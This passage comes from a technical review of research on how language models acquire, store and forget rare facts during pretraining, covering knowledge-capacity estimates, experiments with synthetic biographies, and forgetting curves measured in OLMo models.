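The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but that doesn't really separate the effect of the missing documents from the effect of shorter training. A third model, trained on C4 with a random 30% removed, would have separated them. The shorter training probably explains little of the large drop on common facts, though, since they also report that even five times as much training text usually brings only small gains.

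The deletion covered every document in which the linker had found both names, and judging by the check of 300 documents, most of these did not state the answer. A developer who removed only explicit statements would leave more evidence behind. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) compares narrower and broader deletions while training an English model further on Persian text. The model's recall score in Persian was 30.1% when the researchers removed only the sentences that named both subject and object, and 24.4% when they removed every sentence that named the subject. The English model they started from scored 24.1%. They also tried removing text at random, and concluded that the smaller amount of text did not explain the drop. So sentences about a subject can help a model learn a fact even when they don't name the answer in the form that the researchers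 searched for.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) developed a version of the retraining test that takes less compute. They take a copy of a model saved partway through training, alter the relevant documents in the next stretch of text, and resume training on only that stretch. Replacing documents instead of deleting them keeps the amount of training the same. They found that neither shared names nor standard search methods identify all the text from which a model learns a fact. Deleting the documents found by such a method may therefore not be enough to keep a model from learning the fact.

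### The estimate of a quadrillion parameters

Within the BLOOM family, larger models did better on rare questions, so Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to answer them well. They plotted accuracy on the questions in the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of the number of parameters. The points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit), which they extended until it reached the accuracy of humans or of a strong system trained for the task. The paper's introduction puts the required size at about one quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵), but the section with the calculation puts it at more than one quintillion (10¹⁸).

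Both figures are far beyond the range of the data. The BLOOM models differ in size by a factor of about 300, and the line must be extended by another factor of 5,700 to reach a quadrillion parameters, or 5.7 million to reach a quintillion. A small error in the slope can therefore change the estimate by a large factor. If a model with 10¹¹ parameters scores 10% and the target is 40%, the target requires 10¹⁷ parameters at five points per tenfold increase in size, but 10¹⁶ at six points. The human score is also an odd target for a closed-book test, because the people had the background text in front of them.

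The general trend has held up better than the number. All the BLOOM models learned from the same text, so the line describes the effect of size alone. Developers have also changed the training text and trained on more of it. Gottesman and colleagues tested several open models on PopQA, whose questions are mostly obscure. OLMo-1B answered 10.4% correctly, and its successor OLMo-2-1B, which is about the same size, answered 13.9%. The gain can't be due to size, and the BLOOM line would not have predicted it, but 13.9% is still low.

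A straight line may also be the wrong shape. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and correct. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near 0, steep in the middle and almost flat again near 1. A line fitted to weak models would therefore predict too little progress at first, and eventually too much. In simpler straight-line fits, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the quality score by 22 to 24 points in three of the four model families, while a tenfold increase in the literature on a topic raised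 it by about 8.

These slopes can't simply replace the BLOOM slope in the old calculation, because a model that lists references can choose the ones it knows best, while a trivia question requires one particular fact. The number of works on a topic is also only a rough guide to how often the training text mentions any one of them, and model size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. Still, obscure knowledge increases with model size regularly enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses it to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it.

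### Different designs trained on the same text

Nearly all the models discussed so far are transformers, the usual design for large language models, so their trouble with rare facts might be a weakness of that design. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, tested this by training two transformer designs, GPT-2 and Llama, and two other designs, xLSTM and Mamba2, on the same five billion tokens of English Wikipedia. xLSTM and Mamba2 process text in order and keep a summary of the earlier text in a fixed-size memory. They trained a small version of each design, with 172 to 247 million parameters, and a medium one, with 355 to 432 million.

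They counted the sentences that named both the subject and the object of a fact under any known alias, which is stricter than counting whole documents. They gave the model one statement per option, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", instead of asking for an answer, and took the statement with the highest probability as the model's choice. The table shows the percentage of facts each model got right.

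| Design | Fewer than 1,024 sentences, small | Fewer than 1,024 sentences, medium | 1,024 or more sentences, small | 1,024 or more sentences, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2 | 28.6 | 83.4 | 87.5 |
| Llama | 29.1 | 32.7 | 88.7 | 85.4 |
| xLSTM | 26.4 | 29.0 | 79.4 | 82.2 |
| Mamba2 | 26.8 | 30.5 | 82.2 | 81.4 |

Christoph and colleagues conclude that most models perform similarly on common facts and differ notably on rare ones. The spread in scores is wider for common facts, at 9.3 percentage points against 6.5. But the overall scores imply that only about 3% of the questions concern common facts, so the scores on them are less reliable, and they show no consistent advantage for larger models. On the less common facts, the medium version of every design beat the small one, and Llama did best at both sizes. The conclusion seems right if it means that the models rank consistently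 only on the less common facts. In every model, the gap between the two groups of facts is more than 50 points, far larger than any difference between designs, so difficulty with rare facts is not peculiar to transformers.

To summarize each model in one number, the researchers fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer after x matching sentences:

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α.

A higher α means that the model gains more from each occurrence. The small GPT-2 had the lowest value, 0.084, and the medium Llama the highest, 0.120. For these two models, the curve predicts accuracies of 28% and 34% after ten matching sentences, and 51% and 62% after a thousand. It underestimates accuracy on common facts. For the medium Llama, it predicts 71% after 10,000 sentences, but the model got 85% right on facts with 1,024 or more. With no matching sentences, the curve predicts 12%, which may reflect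 lucky guesses, inference from related facts, or statements that the search missed.

Christoph and colleagues also tested each model at 42 points during training and recounted how often each fact had appeared by then. Accuracy at a given count rose early, as the models learned the language, and then changed little. Halfway through training, a model was about as likely to know a fact it had seen ten times as it was at the end. Models of this size, all under half a billion parameters, apparently do not get much better at learning from a few exposures as training continues. The researchers leave open whether the advantage of larger models continues above a billion parameters.

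Gottesman and colleagues trained models of 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters on their annotated Wikipedia and found almost the opposite effect of size. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly better on rarer ones. The results may differ because these models had to produce the answer, while those of Christoph and colleagues only had to give it a higher probability than the other options, so a modest rise could be enough. The table's group of less common facts also includes facts that appear in up to 1,023 sentences, so some of the improvement there may come from facts that Gottesman and colleagues would count as frequent.

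Frequency only partly determined which facts their largest model knew. Between checkpoints, it learned roughly 8% of the facts that had appeared in one to ten passages and forgot roughly 5% of those that had appeared in more than a thousand.

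## Invented biographies: exposures needed and bits stored

Counts of web documents show only roughly how often a model has seen a fact, and they don't show how much information the fact contains. In their series *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li made both quantities exact by training models on biographies of invented people. Part 3.1 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) tests whether a model can answer questions about facts it has memorized, and Part 3.3 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measures how many such facts a model can store.

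### The information in one biography

Each invented person has a unique name and five attributes that a program draws at random. All options are equally likely and the draws are independent, so an attribute with n options takes log₂ n bits to store.

| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 (200 years, 12 months, 28 days) | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
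| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| All five | | 46.59 |

A random choice between two pronouns adds one more bit, which gives 47.6 bits per person.

The biographies also name the city where each person works, which is a small regularity among arbitrary facts. It is always the city of the employer's headquarters, so it adds no information about a person once the employer is known. A model that has learned the 263 pairs of employer and city, which take at most about 2,100 bits in total, can work out the city for any number of people.

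Names also carry information, because the text uses only some of the 160 million possible ones. With N people, each name adds about log₂(160,000,000/N) bits, or 7.3 bits when there are a million people. Including names, the biographies of a million people contain about 55 million bits.

The program turns each attribute into a sentence using one of about 50 templates, such as "was born on" or "came into this world on". In most of the 2024 experiments, it picked new templates and a new sentence order every time a person appeared. A model could therefore see a person's birthday a thousand times in biographies that were almost all different.

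### Two bits per parameter

To measure what a network has stored, Allen-Zhu and Li looked only at its loss on names and attribute values and ignored its loss on the wording. With losses in bits, the stored knowledge per parameter is

R = N · (log₂ N₀ − ℓ_name + 47.6 − ℓ_value) / P,

where N is the number of people, N₀ is the 160 million possible names, P is the number of parameters, and ℓ_name and ℓ_value are the average losses per person. A network that knows nothing about these particular people has losses of log₂ N₀ and 47.6 bits, so R is zero. If it knows everything, ℓ_value is zero and ℓ_name falls to log₂ N, because it still can't predict whose biography comes next. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from minor terms, no network could reach such losses with fewer bits in its parameters.

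In experiments with invented biographies, networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters were trained on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter. At these rates, storing the facts about a million invented people would need a network of about 27 million parameters with 1,000 exposures per fact, or about 55 million with 100.

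This comparison bears on why a single exposure is usually not enough. A network that stores 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures still has room, since more exposures to the same kind of facts would double what it stores, so training is the limit at that stage. But the researchers chose to test 100 and 1,000 exposures, in networks with about as many facts as they could hold. The results therefore don't show how many exposures a network with plenty of spare capacity needs to learn one birthday.

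The network's design affected how fast it learned more than how much it could eventually store. After 1,000 exposures, the GPT-2, Llama and Mistral designs all stored about 2 bits per parameter. After 100, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as Llama and Mistral. The researchers traced most of this gap to one component, the gated feed-forward layer, which is harder to train. Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 8 after training lost no knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

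From these results, Allen-Zhu and Li predict that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. That comparison is loose because they estimate that these sources have about 20.5 billion words but do not measure how many bits of knowledge the words convey.

### Memorization measured on random strings

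Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small networks, with at most 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and there is nothing to learn except the sequences. They added sequences until the total number of bits stored stopped rising.

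The two figures are compatible because the tasks and the length of training differed. The random sequences were identical every time they appeared, whereas a network trained on biographies also had to learn the sentence templates and recognize each fact in about fifty wordings. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer. Over a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, every sequence in a set of 100,000 would appear about 20,000 times.

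Morris and colleagues' largest datasets again show the effect of fewer exposures. One network stored about 3.6 million bits from most datasets, but only 2.95 million from a set of 4 million sequences and 1.98 million from a set of 8 million. With the settings they describe, the network saw each sequence about 500 times in the 4 million set and 250 times in the 8 million set. They expect it would have stored more with further training.

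With ordinary text, a low loss does not prove memorization, because a model may predict a sentence well from general knowledge. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the same kind of text. The number of bits memorized about a text x is

−log₂ p_ref(x) + log₂ max(p_ref(x), p_model(x)),

which is how much shorter the code for x becomes when the trained model is available as well as the reference. If the reference needs 16 bits for Anna Weber's birthday and the trained model needs 1, the trained model has memorized 15 bits. The value of 2¹⁰⁰ has 31 digits, but a reference that can do the arithmetic also gives it a high probability, so the measure does not count a correct answer as memorization.

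The method depends on the reference model. For web text, the researchers used a model trained on a larger collection that included the same text. If that model had memorized some of the text, their measurement would be too low.

Networks trained on web text memorized individual passages as long as the collection was small enough to fit. When the collection exceeded their capacity, they memorized less about each passage and predicted unseen text better. One explanation Morris and colleagues mention is that a network without room for every passage has to store what the passages share. Large language models train on far more text than they can memorize. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token if it trains on 15 trillion tokens. It can therefore retain only a tiny part of what is specific to individual documents.

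### Useful facts among junk

Much web text consists of facts nobody will ever ask about, such as product serial numbers. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies of the people they would test the model on with seven parts biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people. Hardly anyone in the larger pool appeared more than a few times. They trained for longer so that the useful facts still had their full number of exposures. The table gives the approximate capacity for useful facts, in bits per parameter, calculated from the losses they report. A dash means they give no figure.

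| Exposures to each useful fact | No junk | With junk | With junk, useful text marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 300 | – | 0.33 | 1 |
| 600 | – | 0.67 | – |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 | – |

At 100 exposures, the junk reduced capacity 20-fold. At 1,000 exposures, the paper reports a loss of only 1.3-fold, but its baseline is 100 exposures without junk. Against a baseline of 1,000 exposures without junk, the loss is about 2.6-fold.

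An ideal compressor would avoid this problem by storing the more frequent facts first. The damage apparently comes from a constant supply of new arbitrary facts, and takes more than just a large share of junk in the text. When the junk came from only 1,000 people, whose biographies kept recurring, the capacity for useful facts did not fall at all. Each new fact causes an update that raises the probability of a date or city that will probably never come up again, and these updates may interfere with what the network has learned about the people in the useful biographies. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

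Starting every useful biography with the same special token removed most of the damage. The loss at 100 exposures was 2-fold instead of 20-fold, even though the training included no explanation of the token. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of each page. Real addresses would separate useful text from junk less cleanly, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

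### Memorized text that does not answer questions

The capacity figures come mainly from biographies with varied wording. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li tested training without this variation. They wrote one biography for each of 100,000 people, always with the six sentences in the same order, and trained networks on this text for hundreds of passes. The networks could then reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. They next trained the networks on questions and answers about half of the people and asked the same kinds of question about the other half, where average accuracy was 9.7%. A larger network that saw every biography 1,350 times did no better.

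They got very different results by changing only the text:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order | 9.7 |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41 |
| One wording, five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, random order | 96.6 |

To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read attributes from the network's internal state at different points in a biography. When the network had trained on one fixed text per person, the classifier could hardly identify the employer from the state just after the name. Its accuracy was still about 2% just before the text turned to the person's working life, then rose to nearly 100% at the word before the employer. When the network had trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was nearly 100% as soon as the network had read the name.

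In the fixed-order biographies, the network had linked the employer to everything that came before it, instead of to the name alone. That is enough to predict the training text, because birth date and birth city have 13 million combinations and so identify almost anyone among 100,000 people as well as the name does. Both kinds of link give an equally low training loss, but only a link to the name helps when a question gives nothing else. When the order varies, the name is the only detail that always comes before the employer. This account also fits the result for birth date, which directly followed the name in the fixed text. The network answered 33% of questions about it correctly, far more than for most other attributes.

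Real models are unlikely to fail so completely on a fact they have seen in only one wording. When some of the invented people had many varied biographies, accuracy also rose for people with only one. A network can evidently learn to link facts to names from well-documented people and apply this to others. It can also learn this from questions. When the main training included questions about half of the people, the network correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography.

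A wrong answer to a direct question does not prove that a model hasn't learned a fact, because the model may still complete the original sentence correctly when given the text before it.

### Explanations instead of paraphrases

Invented biographies leave little to vary except wording and order. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) used more complicated material, consisting of 12 computer science papers, 12 court opinions and 12 medical case reports. All were newer than the training text of OLMo-2, the family of models they used. They compared repeating the originals, adding nine paraphrases of each, and adding what they call auxiliary views, which present the same content as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a set of questions and answers. Each version of the training had the same number of tokens about the documents.

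In the test closest to ordinary pretraining, a model with 7 billion parameters resumed training with the material inserted at each of 100 steps. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| Training material | Facts stated in the documents | Conclusions from several facts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the training) | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Originals | 37.2 | 42.1 |
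| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

Auxiliary views improved recall of stated facts even when the model saw the original sentences less often or not at all. The exact wording of the answers appeared less often in the new text than in the originals, so leaked answers do not explain the improvement. The model trained only on auxiliary views learned more of the content than the model trained on repeated originals, but less of the wording, since it gave the original phrases a lower probability. Models with 1 billion parameters gained little from auxiliary views, and the advantage grew from 7 billion upwards.

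Paraphrases had no consistent effect here, which seems to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to batch size, the number of text sequences used in each update. With small batches, a model trained repeatedly on the same documents got worse after about 20 exposures, and paraphrases delayed this until about 40. Larger batches contain more unrelated text, which also prevents the decline, so paraphrases add little. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96, while Chang and colleagues (2024), who found that paraphrases made factual learning worse, used batches of 2,048. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their models, facts and recall tests.

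It is less clear that auxiliary views would help with arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's date of birth. A model that learns from a textbook why a term cancels in an equation needs fewer bits to store the result, but there is no similar explanation to learn for a birth date.

### The plateau before the first facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed networks through training on invented biographies. They tested each person's facts in sentence templates that the network had not seen for that person. Learning went through three stages. First, the network learned how common each date, city or employer was overall. Its loss then stayed for a long time at the lowest level possible without knowing anything about individuals. The network began to learn which facts belonged to which person only after this plateau.

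The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves each person's exposures in a given number of steps, so each person had appeared roughly the same number of times by the end of the plateau, regardless of population size.

During the plateau, the network was developing the connections it needed for recall. A transformer's attention layers determine which earlier words influence a prediction. Until these layers carry information from the name to where the date is predicted, an error on the date produces only a weak correction at the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a new network with its attention patterns replaced by those of a network that had already passed the plateau, and the new network had no plateau.

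So some early exposures to a fact improve the network's ability to recall facts in general without teaching it that fact. The same attention patterns work for recalling facts about anyone, so a network can develop them from a few frequently mentioned people. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, or when training began with a small group of people. The researchers think networks may go through similar plateaus on natural text. That would fit Christoph and colleagues' finding that accuracy at a given number of exposures rises early in training and then changes little.

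The experiment also showed interference. When training continued on new people only, the network lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped it recover but did not prevent the initial loss. The attention patterns stayed almost unchanged, and a small network without attention layers behaved similarly, so the damage seems to occur in the feed-forward layers, where much of a network's factual knowledge is stored.

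### Biographies mixed into web text

A model that trains only on biographies can use all its parameters for them. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports abrupt thresholds when biographies are mixed with educational web pages. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 invented people when biographies made up 10 to 25% of the text, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. With 410 million parameters and 1.28 million people, accuracy was close to zero at 30% and about 80% at 40%.

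Longer training did not remove the threshold. After about 3,000 exposures to each person, the smaller network trained with 20% biographies had still learned almost none of their attributes. Its total capacity was large enough. At 2 bits per parameter, it would hold 140 million bits, while 320,000 people at 46.6 bits each require about 15 million.

Gu and colleagues explain the result by what each bit of memory saves, the same reasoning that Pan and colleagues applied to common and rare facts. If a fact makes up a share f of the training text, storing one more bit about it lowers the average loss by f. The network could instead use that bit for web text. The loss on web text falls with capacity M roughly as A·M^(−α), so one extra bit lowers it by an amount proportional to 1/M^(α+1). An ideal learner therefore stores a fact only if its frequency exceeds a threshold

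f_thres ∝ 1/M^(α+1).

In a larger network, each additional bit of storage improves predictions of web text by less, so rarer facts become worth storing. The change is abrupt because everyone in the dataset appears equally often, so the facts about all of them become worth storing at about the same network size.

To test the formula, the researchers made 100 groups of people appear in the training data at different frequencies and checked which groups each network had learned. The measured exponent was 1.15, compared with 1.28 predicted from the loss on web text. With an exponent of 1.15, a network ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. But the theory assumes a learner that makes the best use of its memory. Such a learner would have ignored the junk in the junk experiment, so the theory does not explain that result, and slow training and interference probably contribute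 as well.

Rules can have a threshold too. Gu and colleagues also mixed in worked examples of calculating the slope of a line between two points, with new numbers every time. The rule is short, but networks failed to learn it when the examples were too rare or the network was too small.

The 410-million-parameter network learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% or less of the text. Unexpectedly, deleting some of them raised accuracy. The researchers kept the share of biographies the same, so each remaining person appeared more often. With a quarter of the people left, the network answered 23.5% of questions about the full set correctly, nearly all it could have known. With half left, it reached 37.5%. With 62.5% left, each person was again too rare, and accuracy fell back to nearly zero.

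These results mean that the number of exposures a network needs to learn a fact varies. A network trained only on biographies stored one bit per parameter after 100 exposures. Another network, trained on biographies mixed with web pages, had learned almost nothing from the biographies after 3,000 exposures.

### Invented people and real ones

The most important similarity between an invented birthday and a stranger's real one is that no other text reveals either. Most real facts are less independent of one another. For example, first names go in and out of fashion, and people often study and work near where they grew up. So 47.6 bits is probably too high for a real person with the same attributes and ranges of values.

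Real people also vary in how often they are mentioned, from heads of state to people who appear only once. Pan and colleagues' uneven version of the data, described earlier, is more realistic in this respect. Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to apply to each fact separately in a real collection, but to be less visible because the facts vary in frequency and difficulty.

An exposure in these experiments is also unusually clear. Each sentence states one attribute, and the person's name appears in that sentence or a few sentences earlier. A web page might give a surname in one paragraph and a date in another, or mention the fact only in passing. A network probably learns less from a hundred such pages than from a hundred invented biographies. However, a large model already trained on other text has a general ability to recall facts about people, so it does not have to go through the plateau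 again for each new person.

Gu and colleagues tested some of this on Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 real people, with ten paraphrases of each. They continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture containing 10% biographies, and it learned the facts in them slowly. They then added short entries that listed only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these entries amounted to 30% of the length of the original biographies, each fact appeared about three times as often, and the model learned about 20 times as many facts.

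## New facts and tasks inserted into the training of OLMo models

The experiments with invented biographies mostly measured what a network knew after hundreds of exposures to each person. To explain why a single exposure is usually not enough, researchers have to track one fact from one training update to the next. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They used OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training text, its exact order and copies of the models saved partway through training. This let them resume training from a saved copy and change only a few passages.

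The researchers had GPT-4 write 120 Wikipedia-style passages about fictional entities. One describes the fortieth government of Mars, under a prime minister named Zorgon. They inserted 40 passages into the training text once each, another 40 ten times each in identical wording, and the remaining 40 ten times each with a new paraphrase every time. The repetitions came 100 steps apart, where a step is one update on a batch of about 4.2 million tokens. After 1,000 steps, they continued training for another 1,500 on ordinary text alone.

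Each passage came with 15 probes, for a total of 1,800. A probe is a sentence without its final phrase. After every training step, the researchers recorded the log probability that the model gave to the missing phrase. Five of the 15 probes copied sentences from the passage, five paraphrased those sentences, and five required the model to combine information from several sentences.

### The rise and fall after one exposure

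The log probability of the right phrase rose as soon as the model trained on the passage. It kept rising for some steps because the optimizer, the procedure that computes the updates, carries part of each update over into the next. After 50 steps only about 0.5% of the carried-over part remains, so Chang and colleagues measured the full gain at the highest value reached within 50 steps.

The log probability then fell as the model trained on other text. If the passage appeared again before the gain had disappeared, the next rise began from a higher level. The first exposure added the most, and later ones added roughly equal amounts. The log probability therefore climbed in a sawtooth pattern over the ten exposures, and after the tenth, it only fell.

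The model improved most on probes that copied a sentence from the inserted passages, less on probes that paraphrased one, and least on probes that stated a conclusion drawn from several. Passages repeated in identical wording produced larger gains than paraphrased passages on all three kinds of probe, but the model lost those gains faster. A thousand steps after the insertions ended, it performed about equally well on both groups of passages. Chang and colleagues think this may partly explain why removing duplicate documents from training text improves models.

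### How long the gain lasts

To measure forgetting, the researchers calculated the share of the gain that remained t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before),

where ℓ is the log probability of the right phrase and ℓ_before is its value before the first exposure. If the log probability was −16 bits before training on the passage, −12 at the peak and −14 some time later, half of the gain remains.

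Plotted against the logarithm of t, the average of R fell roughly in a straight line:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁).

For the model with 7 billion parameters, the decay constant a was between 0.14 and 0.26, depending on the probe, the wording and the stage of training.

The paper writes "log" without giving the base, but the base can be inferred from the points where the lines, if extended, would reach zero gain. The paper gives these points as logarithms of the number of training tokens, from 10.86 to 12.06. With natural logarithms, a value of 11 would mean about 60,000 tokens, less than 2% of a single batch. The base must therefore be 10, so a is the share of the gain lost each time the number of steps grows tenfold.

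If a is 0.2 and the model has lost almost nothing one step after the peak, it keeps 80% of the gain after 10 steps, 60% after 100, 40% after 1,000, 20% after 10,000 and none after 100,000. More than half of the loss comes in the first thousand steps. The fitted lines reach zero after 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 17,000 to 270,000 steps.

### The learnability threshold

Chang and colleagues conclude from these lines that if a fact comes up so rarely that the model loses everything it gained from one exposure before the next, no amount of further training will help the model learn it. They call the longest interval at which gains can still accumulate the learnability threshold. Common facts recur well within this interval, but many long-tail facts might not.

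The researchers present this as a hypothesis. They followed the models for only 1,500 steps after the insertions, so the lines have to be extended 11 to 180 times beyond the data to reach zero. The fitted decay is logarithmic, since it is a straight line against log t, although the researchers call it a power law. A true power law never reaches zero, so it would give no threshold. The decay constants come from passages that the model had seen ten times, and a gain from one exposure may fade at a different rate. The researchers add that the real threshold probably differs between kinds of facts, for example with the number of related facts in the text.

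A fact that recurs within the threshold may still not be learned. Anna Weber's birthday starts at 16 bits of loss. Suppose that each exposure lowers the loss by 4 bits, and that 60% of the accumulated gain is left at the next exposure. The gain then peaks at 4 bits after the first exposure, 6.4 after the second and 7.8 after the third, and it levels off at 10. At least 6 bits of loss remain, so the model never gives the right date a probability above about 1 in 64, however long training lasts. If 80% is left each time, the gain passes 15 bits at the seventh exposure, and the model gives the right date a probability of more than a half.

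This may be why the threshold looks so low compared with other evidence. A fact at the threshold would appear between one and about 20 times in 1.5 trillion tokens of training, whereas accuracy on trivia questions keeps rising as the number of relevant documents grows into the thousands. Chang and colleagues measured only probabilities and never asked the models to produce an answer, so the experiment doesn't show how many exposures a correct answer requires.

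### Model size, training time and batch size

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model, even when both trained at the same learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. The larger model also seems to forget more slowly. For the checkpoints at about 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, the smaller model would lose its gains 2 to 37 times sooner, according to the fitted lines. However, the smaller model had a higher learning rate in those runs, which may account for part of the difference.

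A model learned a similar amount from each exposure whether it had trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. Developers normally reduce the learning rate during training, which could have hidden an improvement, so the researchers repeated the test with the same constant rate for all three checkpoints. The later checkpoints still learned no more per exposure and did not forget more slowly. Chang and colleagues suggest that training on more text helps mainly because more facts appear often enough for the model to learn them. This agrees with what Christoph and colleagues found when they tested models at intervals during training.

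Training with smaller batches made the model forget after processing less text. With 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048, each exposure produced a larger gain, but the fitted lines reached zero after only 1.7 to 8.7 billion tokens. The difference is much smaller when measured in updates, at about 6,500 to 33,000 for the smaller batches and 17,000 to 270,000 for the larger ones. Forgetting apparently depends more on the number of updates than on the amount of text processed, and large batches fit more text into each update.

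### Which features a network has room for

Chang and colleagues measured forgetting but did not explain why larger models forget less. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They first worked it out for a small artificial network that learns several tasks at once.

Each task in their model depends on several features of the input. Task k makes up a share π_k of the training examples, and its j-th feature contributes λ_{k,j} to the correct output. The network has a width of N, which means it can represent N features, and all tasks share this space. The loss on a task is the sum of the contributions of the features that the network leaves out. Averaged over all examples, the loss is

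L = Σ_k π_k · (sum of λ_{k,j} over the features of task k that are left out).

Representing one more feature therefore lowers L by exactly

u_{k,j} = π_k · λ_{k,j},

which Huang and colleagues call the feature's utility. The features in the model do not overlap, so their savings simply add up, and the best network of width N represents the N features with the highest utility.

For example, suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and each task's features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's main feature has a utility of 0.05. A network of width four learns only the common task's first four features. A network of width five also learns the rare task's main feature, which has a higher utility than the common task's fifth. A rare task whose output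 depends on many small features would need a wider network, because each of those features has a low utility.

The ranking follows the same reasoning as the frequency cutoffs of Pan and colleagues and of Gu and colleagues. Huang and colleagues tested the ranking by training networks on 32 tasks with very unequal frequencies. In the simplest version, where each task has a single feature, the k-th most common task should need a network of width k, and the results matched this almost exactly. In the main version, training ten times longer did not lower the loss of networks that were too narrow.

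### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The utility ranking describes the network at the end of training, so it does not explain how the widest networks retained a feature that appears in one example out of 400 until its next appearance.

Huang and colleagues answer this with a bound on how hard the common tasks pull on the network. If δ is the part of the common tasks' loss that the network has not yet removed, and μ₁ is the highest utility among their features, then the combined gradient of the common tasks, which sets the direction and size of their updates, is at most

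2√(μ₁δ).

A wide network can represent nearly everything in the common tasks. Once it does, δ is close to zero and examples of those tasks hardly change the network. A narrow network doesn't have room for all the common features, so every batch keeps moving its few units towards the ones it still lacks. These changes erase what it learned from the last rare example.

The simplest case has one unit and two tasks. Let θ be the small angle by which a rare example has turned the unit away from the common task's feature. Each common example turns it part of the way back, and after G of them

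θ_G ≈ e^(−2ηG) · θ₀,

where η is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, only about 14% of the turn remains after 100 common examples. The rare feature holds its place only in a network wide enough that the weakest common feature it represents has a lower utility than the rare one.

Forgetting in this artificial network is exponential, much faster than Chang and colleagues found in OLMo. If 60% of a gain remained after 100 steps, exponential decay would leave less than 1% after 1,000 steps, whereas the logarithmic line leaves 40%. The one-unit case can explain why forgetting happens, but its formula is not suitable for predicting how long a real model retains a fact.

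To separate forgetting from rarity, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then put all the missing examples into one batch. This lengthened the gaps between examples without changing the task's overall frequency. Narrow networks learned the rare task from each of these batches but lost almost all of it by the next, while wide networks retained enough to improve from one batch to the next. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but they hurt narrow ones far more.

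### Rare tasks in OLMo models of five sizes

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and inserted examples of two invented tasks. Both tasks assign a secret number from 0 to 99 to each of 100 arbitrary words. In the comparison task, two words are followed by a label that shows whether the first has the lower number. In the addition task, each example has three words, and the third word's number is the sum of the first two words' numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers used half for training and half for testing.

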